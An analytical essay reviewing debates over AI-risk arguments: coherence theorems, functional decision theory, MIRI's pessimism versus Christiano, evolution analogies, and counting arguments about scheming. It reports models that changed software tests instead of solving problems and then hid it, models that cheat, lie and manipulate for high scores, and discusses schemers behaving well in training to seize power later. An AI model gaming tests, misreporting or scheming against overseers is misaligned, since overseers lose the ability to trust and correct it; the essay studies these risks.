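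Shah's objection is easiest to follow with a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the robot's next action, and define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is what the robot would in fact do after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The robot scores 100 over 100 steps, and any robot that behaves differently at even one step scores less. The twitching robot therefore maximises this function, though nobody would say it was trying to achieve anything. A function like this can be constructed for any behaviour. Even the agent that paid $3 to get its own painting back maximises a utility function that ranks that exact sequence of trades above every other. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes from Shah's argument that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, and that coherence therefore cannot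 exclude behaviour without goals.

Shah also pointed out that in a world without chance, where the AI can predict everything, most of the axioms are irrelevant and only transitivity, roughly, remains. If advanced AI would be dangerous in such a world too, as most people who fear it would presumably agree, the danger can't come from the axioms about lotteries, and it would be very odd to derive human extinction from transitivity.

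The construction relies on utility that depends on whole histories, including the agent's own actions. Coherence rules out more behaviour if utility depends only on results. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, considers agents that value only the state of the world at some final time. Suppose an agent can turn a lamp red or blue from either of two rooms and cares only about the lamp's final colour. If it chooses red from one room and blue from the other, it can't strictly prefer either colour. An observer could therefore detect an inconsistency in such an agent, but only after learning that it cares about final states, which coherence alone doesn't establish.

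Defenders of the argument have tried to fill the gap. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that Shah's reasoning is "technically sound" but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but the claim in her title is weaker than the one he attacked, since a force towards goal-directed behavior does not guarantee it.

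One possible connection is simplicity. An agent with ten actions available at each of 100 steps has 10^100 possible action sequences, and no computer could store an arbitrary response to each. Real agents therefore need a compact rule, such as "do whatever brings about this result". But "twitch" is also a compact rule, so simplicity can't be enough by itself.

Training is a better candidate. Developers often score an AI system on what it achieves, and a system that spends resources on trades that leave it where it started will usually achieve less. Training should remove this behaviour, along with any preference for circular trades that might have justified it. This is a good reason to expect AI systems with goals, and Shah doesn't dispute it. He thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems. He objects that the argument then depends on how people train AI, which is an empirical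 matter, although its defenders had presented it as a consequence of mathematics.

That correction was more reassuring in 2018 than it is now. Companies now reward agents for results, and the OpenAI agents behind the break-ins of summer 2026 were plainly pursuing a goal. Shah's objection still refutes a bad argument for expecting every intelligent system to pursue goals, but it doesn't make the systems companies build any safer.

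### Thornley's missing theorem

Thornley disputes the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examined the results that safety researchers had cited for this claim and found that none establishes it.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
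|---|---|---|
| The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey | Which preferences fit expected utility | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone can lead an agent into a sure loss if its beliefs break the rules of probability | Any limit on its preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Beliefs that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any limit on its preferences |
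| The complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy dominates maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | A reason to accept completeness and transitivity, which the theorem assumes |

The mistake seems to go back to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who tried to show that an agent without vulnerabilities must maximize expected utility. According to Thornley, he overlooked completeness.

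Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take the first as soon as it contains $11. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar, which would have settled the matter if they had been indifferent. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. The distinction is a reply to the argument that completeness is harmless because an agent always has to choose something. An agent that sometimes picks *X* and sometimes *Y* could be indifferent, or it could have a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences.

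A trader can try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg, and the trader offers to swap it for the album. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The trader then offers to return the egg for the album and $1. The agent also has no preference between keeping the album and paying $1 to have the egg instead, so it may accept again. It then has the egg but $1 less than if it had kept the egg from the start.

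But the agent can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. When it took the album, it turned down the egg. An egg minus a dollar is worse than an egg, so the agent refuses the second trade and keeps the album. It is no worse off by its own standards, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

Thornley shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can work backwards from the later ones. Suppose the agent has turned down *W* and must now choose between *X* and *Y*. If *X* is worse than *W*, the rule makes it take *Y*. That would go against its preferences only if *Y* were worse than *X*. But then *Y* would also be worse than *W*, and an agent that foresaw both outcomes would have taken *W*.

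The rule makes the agent's behaviour depend on its past, which may seem strange. An agent that has given up the egg refuses an offer that another agent with the same album might accept. But the agent still has its preference gap. If the trader offered the egg plus $1, the agent could either accept or refuse, since that offer is not worse than the egg it turned down.

Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms (transitivity, independence and continuity) all assume that the agent has complete preferences. If an advanced AI system can have gaps in its preferences without losing anything, those arguments don't apply to it either.

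### Replies to Thornley

Some replies concern terminology. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* calls the title plainly wrong because the cited theorems exist, and thinks Thornley needed a more compelling argument against completeness. Others use "coherence theorem" loosely, for any result showing that an agent has some orderly property if it avoids some kind of self-defeating choice. Many theorems fit that definition, but the argument for danger depends on the particular one that leads to expected utility, so the looser definition doesn't answer the objection.

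A more interesting reply is that training would remove incompleteness. Suppose that an agent values eggs and photographs and has no exchange rate between them. A fair coin will decide which of two trades it receives:

- lose one egg and gain three photographs
- lose one photograph and gain three eggs

Neither trade on its own is better or worse than doing nothing, so the agent may refuse both. Before the coin lands, though, a plan to accept whichever trade comes up gains an average of one egg and one photograph, since 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If the agent cares about averages, it should prefer that plan to refusing. More generally, if no mixture of other plans beats an agent's plan on both goods, the agent must trade as if it had a fixed exchange rate between them. Training that rewards both goods would then push the agent towards such a rate, and so towards complete preferences.

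Thornley's rule doesn't block this argument, because the agent loses by refusing trades, not by accepting a bad series of them. The argument makes it reasonable to expect training to close many gaps, but it doesn't show that training closes all of them, because a gap doesn't lower an agent's score in training if the developers never reward or penalise the choices it affects.

Developers might even want to keep some gaps in an AI system's preferences. A system with no preference between stopping today and stopping next week would have no reason to give up anything, even something small, for the extra week. That could help with the shutdown problem, which MIRI never solved. Developers would need experiments to find out whether the gap would survive further training for competence, since the money pump argument can't settle that.

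### Functional decision theory and Newcomb's problem

Even an agent with coherent preferences needs a way to evaluate its actions. Philosophers mostly choose between two decision theories, and MIRI proposed a third.

| Theory | What the agent asks about each action |
|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | What would this action cause? |
| Evidential decision theory | What should I expect, given the news that I did this? |
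| Functional decision theory | What would happen if my decision procedure gave this answer wherever it runs? |

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe agents that look for the best output of their decision function, whereas other theories look for the best physical act. Two copies of the same decision procedure give the same output for the same input without affecting each other, as two identical calculators do.

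The theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. A predictor sets out a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box or take both. The predictor put the million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. Its predictions are right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

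An agent that treats its choice as linked to the prediction calculates:

- closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

It takes only the closed box. A causal decision theorist replies that the money is already in place. If *q* is the probability that the million is there, taking only the closed box is worth $1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is.

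Both calculations are correct, and the dispute is about which one should guide the choice. The dispute does not require a nearly perfect predictor, because with these amounts the first method favours taking only the closed box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

Evidential decision theory also recommends taking one box here, but in MIRI's view it goes wrong when a correlation has nothing to do with the agent's reasoning. If a gene caused both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself were harmless, an evidential decision theorist might give up smoking because it would be evidence of having the gene. A functional decision theorist would smoke, because the gene contains no copy of their decision procedure.

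### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz published much of his referee report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares defending functional decision theory in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He had advised a philosophy journal to ask for major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round and the editors rejected it. He wanted to explain why academic philosophers don't find the theory appealing and why he thinks it is false.

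In one of Schwarz's examples, someone has a secret that would ruin them, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim is sure never to be in such a situation again. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because blackmailers seldom threaten people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, since the victim has already been threatened and can't change that. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

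Functional decision theory recommends refusing to pay only if the blackmailer almost never errs. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and that the blackmailer mispredicts the victim's response with probability *e*. A policy of refusing then loses $1,000,000*e* on average and a policy of paying loses $1 × (1 − *e*), so refusing is better only if *e* is below about one in a million. If the blackmailer were right 99 per cent of the time, refusing would lose $10,000 on average and paying 99 cents, so functional decision theory would recommend paying too. The advice Schwarz finds insane therefore applies only to predictors far more accurate than any that exist.

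In another of his examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He also thinks his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, so he has children and is miserable. A causal decision theorist in his place would stay childless and be content.

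Heighn, who defends the theory in *The omnizoid heighn FDT debate 1*, calls this comparison unfair because the two men face different problems. The causal decision theorist benefits because his father reasoned differently from him. If each man's father had reasoned as his son does, the functional decision theorist would exist and the causal one probably wouldn't. This makes the comparison more even, but Schwarz could still reply that a man wondering whether to have children has already been born.

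Schwarz's technical objection is harder to answer. A decision procedure is a mathematical function. If it outputs "one box", the agent has to consider what would happen if it output "two boxes", which is like considering what would happen if 2 + 2 were 5. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement, so it would follow both that the closed box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no account of how to reason from such impossible suppositions, and without one, nobody can program the theory in full.

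Schwarz also doubts that anyone needs a new decision theory to get cooperative agents. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish causal decision theorist confesses. But if each clone cares equally about both sentences, only the total matters. If the other clone stays silent, staying silent makes the total two years instead of ten, and if the other confesses, the total is ten either way, so an ordinary causal decision theorist with these preferences has no reason to confess.

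Defenders object that this changes the problem instead of solving it. They are right as far as the theory of rational choice goes, but changing an AI system's preferences may be a good solution for someone building one.

### MacAskill and the bomb

The best-known case in the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) has a person choose between two open boxes, Left and Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn the person to death if they take that box. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she expected the person to take Right, and she would have left the box empty if she had expected them to take Left. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. The person can see the bomb, is alone in the universe and will never face another prediction.

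Under functional decision theory, the person should choose Left. If their decision procedure outputs "Left", the predictor's simulation of them almost certainly did too, in which case there would have been no bomb. MacAskill thinks this is absurd. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. The person knows that Left means death and Right means losing $100, so by this principle they should choose Right.

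The disagreement is about when to do the sums.

| | As a policy, before the prediction | As an act, after seeing the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Left | A 1 in 10^24 chance of death, otherwise no cost | Certain death |
| Right | $100 | $100 |

If the person values their life at $10 million, a policy of taking Left costs them an average of 10^7 ÷ 10^24, or 10^−17, dollars. It is the cheaper policy unless they value their life at more than $10^26, about a trillion times the world's annual economic output.

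Abram Demski defended this way of counting in a comment that MacAskill quotes, arguing that a good decision theory achieves the highest expected utility by the probabilities that held before the problem began. A commenter on MacAskill's post compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who made a good bet, at a trillion trillion to one in their favour, and lost. MacAskill answers that such a rule would have him order an avocado sandwich because he used to expect to like avocado, even after he had tasted avocado and hummus and preferred hummus. This objection fails because a policy can depend on what someone learns. "Order whichever I turn out to like" has higher expected utility by the earlier probabilities than "always order avocado".

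The gambler comparison has its own weakness, because the person looking at the bomb can still take Right, whereas a gambler who has lost can't take the bet back. Anyone who defends judging policies has to explain why that person should stick to a plan that was good on average when they know it is about to kill them.

A rescue in the desert is a more sympathetic example. A driver finds someone dying of thirst and will take them to the city only if he predicts they will pay him $1,000 on arrival. Suppose he is right 99 per cent of the time and the traveller values their life at $1 million. A traveller who would pay can expect 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010, while one who wouldn't can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. Once in the city, neither gains anything by paying, yet most people would want to be the sort of traveller who pays.

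*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) uses this case to try to reconcile the two sides. It proposes that functional decision theory is a theory of commitment, about which promises to oneself are worth making and keeping. Someone can then agree with MacAskill that taking Left is irrational at the moment of choice, and with MIRI that it would have been good to be bound to take it. The post also revises the case, because the original leaves unclear whether the person in the predictor's simulation saw a bomb. If the simulated person saw an empty box, the real person can adopt the policy "Left if it is empty, Right if there is a bomb" and has no reason to take Left and burn. The revised version specifies that the predictor considered what the person would do on seeing the bomb.

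A real person would also have to consider that the story about the predictor may be false. If there is a chance *f* that someone put a bomb in Left regardless of any prediction, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of $10 million × *f*, which exceeds $100 once *f* is above 1 in 100,000. Few people could be that sure of a stranger's note, so a sensible functional decision theorist would usually take Right as well.

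MacAskill's other objections don't require exotic predictors. A predictor might rely only on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and English people two, without modelling anyone's reasoning. Functional decision theory would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although the case for taking one never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. The theory's advice also depends on whether two physical systems run the same algorithm, and MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about this. If a foreign calculator shows "−4" where an ordinary one shows "4", it may be computing something else, or its makers may use the minus sign to mean "positive".

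The commenter who had read MacAskill's draft replies that causal decision theory also assumes a description of the world's causal structure. It does, but scientists have good methods for finding out what causes what, and nobody has a comparable method for finding out what depends on an algorithm's output.

MacAskill suggests judging acts and characters separately. It may be right to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and also right to be someone who cooperates, if other people can tell what sort of person they are dealing with. He thinks the best thing to program into an AI system is much messier than any of the three theories, because it depends on the system's surroundings and computing power. This is probably the most important point for MIRI's purposes. Someone building a reliable agent needs to know whether engineers can implement the theory and whether the resulting agent behaves well,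 much more than whether philosophers call its choice in the bomb case rational. Functional decision theory isn't complete enough for anyone to test its implementation or the agent's behavior.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a blog post from June 2026, renews the criticism that the theory is both underspecified and implausible. It points out that the theory's followers would do badly under a government that tortured them for following it. A LessWrong reply with the same title answers that one can invent such a government for any theory, and that functional decision theory wins on "fair" problems. Schwarz had already objected that nobody has defined a fair problem without favouring one side.

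### Preferences in language models

Disputes about coherence, unlike those about bombs and predictors, can draw on evidence from real systems. The 2025 paper *Utility Engineering* reported that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. This supports the view that training will produce agents that resemble expected-utility maximisers, and it counts against the view that language models merely repeat unrelated opinions from their training text. It is less of a problem for Thornley, who claims that advanced agents could have incomplete preferences without loss, not that they will.

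Evidence that a model ranks outcomes consistently hardly affects Shah's objection, because a model can do this when asked and still do nothing to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. To show that it has goals in the sense that worries MIRI, researchers would have to observe it giving something up to get an outcome it ranks highly.

Completeness needs a separate test, because a model that has to pick one of two answers will pick one whether or not it has a preference. The test could use Thornley's extra dollar. Suppose a model chooses the egg in 50 of 100 trials and the album in the other 50. The researchers then add $1 to the egg and repeat the question. If the model now chooses the egg nearly every time, it was indifferent before. If it still divides its choices about evenly, it may have a preferential gap, though the researchers would also have to check that it notices the dollar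 in simpler choices.

Other studies dispute that language models have stable preferences. If a model's choice changes with the order of the options or trivial rewording, a utility function fitted to one set of its answers predicts its later choices poorly. These results weaken the claim that training has already produced coherent agents, but they don't show that Thornley's kind of agent exists. A preferential gap is a consistent pattern, and an agent that follows his rule has to remember what it turned down. A model that simply contradicts itself could lose money to the trader with the three paintings.

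## Disputes among safety researchers over MIRI's pessimism

Many researchers who doubt MIRI's mathematics share its fear of AI, but few are as confident that the worst will happen. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of an existential catastrophe. The gap comes mainly from disagreement about whether people can learn to align AI before a mistake becomes fatal. Paul Christiano, who has argued about this with MIRI for years, now calls the danger acute, but mostly for reasons that differ from MIRI's.

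### Why MIRI's leaders expect failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out his reasons in 2022 in a long numbered list, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He is not asking for perfect alignment. He would accept a powerful system that did one enormous engineering task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people. He doesn't think alignment is impossible either, and says that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He thinks they will fail with the methods and the time they have. His 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes much the same case for general readers. It rests on three premises:

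1. Training does not instil the goals that developers choose.
2. The worst failures appear only once a system is capable enough to be dangerous.
3. People get one attempt at aligning such a system, because failure kills them.

The premise about training is based on the fact that many goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose developers reward an assistant whenever users rate its advice highly. It might come to care about helping users, about high ratings, or about something else that usually went with them. Nobody could tell these goals apart until the assistant found a way to get high ratings without helping. Yudkowsky argues that training can correct a false belief, such as the expectation that a bridge will hold, because the bridge falls. Nothing similar corrects an unintended goal that fits every case in training. He concludes that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations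 better than its good behaviour will.

His main evidence is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. By his reckoning, human behaviour still served reproduction fairly well when farming began, some 40,000 years into humanity's 50,000-year rise, and stopped doing so only later, during a burst of new technology. He therefore thinks an AI's long record of good behaviour would not be very reassuring.

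Yudkowsky expects the worst failures to stay hidden. A weak system has no real chance of overpowering its makers, so nobody can observe what it would do if it had one. A smarter system might behave well because it knows people are watching. He guesses that about half of alignment problems appear before this kind of deception does. If so, the rest would first arise in systems that already had a reason to hide them.

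Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having only one attempt. Developers can study weak systems as often as they like, but they can't learn from a failure that kills them. They can't wait indefinitely either, since he expects that within two years of the first developer being able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The book compares the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch. He made the point again in a May 2026 post on "irretrievability", which Shapira (2026) discusses in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy*.

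A project can succeed even with only one attempt. In 2012 NASA successfully lowered a rover onto Mars from a hovering crane it had never used on a mission. But the engineers understood gravity and rockets very well, and MIRI argues that nobody understands trained networks nearly as well.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 points of agreement and then 27 of disagreement. He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He also expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time.

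Many of these disputes concern speed. Yudkowsky seems to expect AI to improve itself extremely fast before it can contribute much to other fields. Christiano expects AI to do AI research much as people do and to get better at it gradually. In Yudkowsky's usual illustration, a superintelligent system emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins, and ends up with microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. Christiano replies that before any AI could do this, earlier systems would have either killed people "in more boring ways" or transformed human research. He argues that an AI could not easily hide its abilities in the meantime, because training selects for impressive results and would weed out a system that held back.

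Gradual progress would also let developers align AI in smaller steps. Yudkowsky imagines them aligning a weak system and hoping that its good behaviour survives in a far more intelligent one. Christiano points out that developers can continue training a system as its intelligence grows, so each change may be small. This helps only if they notice what goes wrong along the way. If each of 50 small steps had a 1 per cent chance of introducing a flaw that went unnoticed, the chance of avoiding all such flaws would be about 60 per cent (0.99^50).

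A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests a middle position, in which progress might be gradual while systems learn from existing data, then jump once developers find out how to generate much better data through trial and error or self-play.

Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he objects that Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that they can't learn anything from earlier failures in weaker systems. He argues that researchers can build toy versions of alignment failures and see which remedies work. He also denies that deception, which appears halfway through the list of problems, prevents researchers from studying the later ones. If people fail to solve deception, he argues, they die anyway, and if they solve it, they can study whatever comes next.

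That seems right as long as the solution lasts. A method that stopped deception in today's systems but failed unnoticed in later ones would leave people worse off than if they knew they had no solution.

The third large disagreement is over whether AI can help with alignment research. Christiano expects AI systems to speed up this research considerably before they become catastrophically dangerous, partly because checking an answer is usually much easier than finding it. For example, most people would need a while to factor 8,051 but could quickly check that it equals 83 × 97. Yudkowsky thinks nobody can check the plans that matter, and he argued similarly in 2012 against Karnofsky's proposal for "tool AI".

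People can check some alignment research, such as a proof or an experiment they can rerun, but they have no quick way to check the claim that a new training method will keep a superintelligent system honest. Christiano's hope therefore depends on dividing the research into pieces that people can check. A critic replying to alignment researcher Seth Herd's post *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* raises a different difficulty, arguing that an AI creative enough to make real progress on alignment would already be about as creative as humanity, and that whatever process produced it would probably soon produce something smarter.

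Yudkowsky also cites MIRI's failed attempt to describe an agent that would let people shut it down. He compares training a system to accept shutdown with training a good calculator to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. He expects that the training may instill the exception, but that the exception will probably break on unfamiliar problems. Christiano thinks MIRI's failure is weak evidence, because MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

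He doesn't claim that alignment is easy. His main complaint is that Yudkowsky makes "confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". One reply to Herd's post tries to explain that confidence. It suggests that other researchers might give many of MIRI's claims about how a powerful mind must work an 80 per cent chance of being true, while MIRI's leaders give all of them at least 95 per cent. If five such claims are independent, the chance that all are true is 33 per cent at 80 per cent each and 77 per cent at 95 per cent each, so even 95 per cent confidence in each claim would not justify 90 per cent confidence in all five.

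### The 2021 debates and their predictions

Many of these arguments came up in a series of written conversations that MIRI published in late 2021. Yudkowsky debated Richard Ngo and Christiano, and the last discussion was between Shah and Yudkowsky, with comments from Ngo, Soares and others.

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued mostly about whether AI could do important scientific work without becoming dangerous. Ngo thought a system might propose useful plans without having large goals of its own. Yudkowsky answered that the plans themselves are dangerous, because a search powerful enough to find a plan that changes the world will also find ways around people who get in its way. In a comment on Christiano's list, someone who had debated Yudkowsky recalled that Yudkowsky often mentioned how hard his ideas were to explain, and took this as a sign that he didn't understand them well enough to be so confident.

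Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn their dispute over takeoff speed into predictions. In 2018, Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas at a normal 3 per cent, doubling takes over 23 years. Neither kind of doubling has come close to happening, so growth figures can't yet settle the dispute.

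On one smaller question that has since been settled, Christiano gave AI an 8 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which is evidence of about two to one in favour of Yudkowsky's judgement on questions of this kind. Christiano also gave AI a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem, which the systems that reached gold standard failed to solve.

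The bet is weak evidence about whether AI progress comes in sudden jumps. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, and AI could have beaten their forecasts through steady progress that was faster than either expected. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports that Christiano said the speed of AI progress was the most obvious thing he had got wrong.

Yudkowsky has also made wrong predictions. Christiano notes that Yudkowsky bet against the Higgs boson, which physicists later found, and expected real AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry. Christiano also complains that many of Yudkowsky's ideas have testable consequences only at a later stage of AI development, which makes them nearly impossible to judge beforehand.

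### Whether evolution is a good model of training

Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy for AI training because nobody was steering it, and he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. If people bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thinks the results would probably be friendly and correctable across the present range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of the friendly humans carefully ran the programme, he thinks it might break down only far beyond current human abilities. Another researcher, who agreed with nearly everything else on Christiano's list, was quite unsure what such breeding would produce.

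Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, made a more thorough objection in his 2023 essay "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn". In MIRI's analogy, the Stone Age is training and the modern world is where the trained system goes wrong. But nobody alive today grew up in the Stone Age, and people acquire most of their tastes during their own lives, from what their brains reward. Someone who loves ice cream learned to love it by eating it. Pope sees this as ordinary learning from a reward, which gives no reason to expect a system to change its goals when it leaves training.

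Pope has another explanation for the burst of human progress. Natural selection acts once a generation, while a brain learns all the time. Even at one learning step a second, a brain takes about 2.2 billion steps in 70 years. Before people could pass on much knowledge, most of that learning was lost when they died. Culture let people pass it on, and progress sped up enormously. Developers already keep what a network learns, so Pope sees no similar waste for AI to remove.

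In a second essay that year, Pope and Nora Belrose, then at the research group EleutherAI, argued that developers have far more control over a network than evolution had over the brain. Developers can read every number in the network, and gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how to adjust each one.

Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this. In MIRI's list, he predicts that readers will say gradient descent controls its results more tightly than natural selection does, and replies that they are dismissing the only known case in which an optimising process produced general intelligence. One case is still very little evidence. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from few trials, one failure in one trial gives a two-thirds chance that the next will fail. That figure assumes that training a network is exactly like evolution, and it is still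 well short of 90 per cent.

Pope's objection casts more doubt on when the failure is expected to happen than on whether it will happen. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as they do when an AI gets a high score by cheating, and they can read every number in a network without knowing what the numbers mean. AI that does AI research could also cause a burst of progress through a process unrelated to human culture.

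### Counting possible goals

Another argument for pessimism concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined scheming in a 2023 report and gave it about a 25 per cent chance in the goal-directed systems he considered. One argument he discussed is that a sincerely helpful system needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since doing well in training would help with most of them. On this argument, there are many more possible schemers, so training seems more likely to produce one.

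Belrose and Pope replied in "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. For example, suppose a network should output the first digit of a string of four binary digits, and it trains on eight of the 16 possible strings. A rule that fits the training data could give either answer for each of the other eight strings, so 2^8, or 256, rules fit, and only one of them is right for all 16 strings. If all 256 were equally likely, the network would have a 50% chance of getting each new string right and a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right.

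With strings of ten binary digits and 100 training examples, 2^924 rules fit the training data. Most of them overfit, meaning that they match that data but fail elsewhere. But training doesn't choose among the rules at random, and real networks often do well on examples they haven't seen.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that this counts the wrong things, and that the relevant question is how easily a network can implement each rule, which usually favors simple rules. One way to represent this advantage is to give a program of length *ℓ* bits the weight 2^(−*ℓ*), as AIXI does with possible worlds. If "copy the first digit" takes 5 bits and a table listing an answer for each of the 16 strings takes 16 bits, the copying rule gets 2,048 times as much weight as the table.

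| | Programs that fit | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first digit | 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Table of answers | 256 | 1/65,536 | 1/256 |

The simple rule now has eight times the total weight of all the tables, which is much closer to what happens in practice. But a schemer doesn't need a long table. Suppose a helpful goal and each bad goal take 20 bits apiece, and the reasoning "behave well for now" takes another 5. Each schemer then has 1/32 of the helpful system's weight. Ten schemers would together have about a third of its weight, and 1,000 would outweigh it by about 31 to 1.

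Nobody knows the real lengths or how many simple bad goals there are, so the repaired argument can support almost any probability. Belrose and Pope also reject the assumption that a network contains a separate goal that training could swap for another. They expect it to contain a collection of learned habits instead, much as Shah did in 2019. Their example refutes the simple counting argument, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely.

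### Objections to the 2025 book

Several reviewers who take the danger seriously were not convinced by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, objected that the book's claim that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning superintelligence seems to need a sudden intelligence explosion, which the book hardly defends. She argued that if AI improves slowly, people can learn from a long series of systems that resemble the dangerous one. Max Harms of MIRI replied that however slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that could win a conflict with humanity, and nobody will have tested how such a system behaves when it can win.

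Harms is right that slow progress does not remove the final step, but it probably makes that step smaller. A pilot's first solo flight is also a single attempt, and it usually goes well because the last flight with an instructor was nearly the same. Whether the final step for AI would be similar depends on how much a system's behaviour changes when it knows it can win.

William MacAskill, the philosopher who criticised functional decision theory, thought the book moved too easily from imperfect alignment to catastrophic misalignment. An AI with somewhat wrong goals might prefer cooperating with people to a risky attempt to seize power. Suppose it can have 1 unit of resources for certain, or try for 100 and get nothing if it fails. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount will try whenever its chance of success is above 1 per cent. If their value to it is the square root of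 the amount, so that 100 units are worth only 10 times as much as 1, it will try only when its chance is above 10 per cent.

MIRI generally answers that a superintelligent system would be almost sure to win. At a 99 per cent chance of success, both of these AIs would make the attempt. Leaving people alive would also use resources that the system could put to other purposes. MacAskill's suggestion is therefore more useful for systems that might lose, but those systems may do most of the work of making later ones safe.

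Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, enjoyed most of the book but found it too pessimistic about what people could do with AI systems of that intermediate kind. He researches how to get useful work from systems that may be misaligned while preventing them from doing serious damage. The book's objection to such plans is that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust with the job. This disagreement repeats the one between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

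### What trained models have shown

Both sides could cite experiments from 2025 and 2026. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Soares described an AI that changed the tests for a piece of software instead of solving the problem. When users complained, it admitted the mistake, then did it again and hid what it had done. He concluded that the AI in some sense knows what its users want and does something else anyway.

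Christiano now reports much the same pattern. According to a summary of his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

This supports the premise that developers don't get the goals they choose, though not quite in the way Yudkowsky expected. He argued that training a system on a target does not make it pursue that target, but a model that aims for high scores is pursuing something very close to what its training rewarded. His list also covers this case, since he thinks a powerful system that pursued only its reward would seize control of the reward and kill anyone who might interfere. A prediction of disaster in both cases is harder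 to test, but it could still be correct.

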